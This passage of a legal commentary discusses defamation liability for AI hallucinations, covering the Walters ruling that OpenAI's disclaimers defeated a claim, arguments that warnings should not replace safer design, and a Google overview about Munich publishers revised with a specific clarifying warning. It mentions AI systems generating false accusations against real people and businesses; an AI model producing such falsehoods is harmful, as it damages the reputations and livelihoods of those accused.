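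Even a warning that changes nobody's behavior can reduce a company's liability. In *Walters*, the court asked what a reasonable reader with Riehl's knowledge would believe, so OpenAI did not have to show that its disclaimers had ever stopped anyone from believing a false accusation. Its law firm, Gibson Dunn, credits the victory partly to how "meticulously" the company warns users. Goldman points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits over hallucinations are not viable.

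That would give companies a reason to add notices whether or not they work, and less reason to pay for checking accusations. American product liability law guards against this by not letting a warning replace a reasonable safer design, and New York's bill on licensed advice would not let a notice waive liability. Courts in defamation cases could instead ask for evidence that the notice works. A company that relies on its disclaimer could show people a false accusation against a contractor, with and without the notice, and measure how many would hire the contractor in each case.

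Before the hearing in April 2026, Google changed its overview about the Munich publishers to include a warning that might pass such a test. It said that the publisher was not to be confused with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts. A customer who read that would learn which accusation did not apply and could order a book without checking anything. A generic notice would mainly have helped Google defend itself in court.
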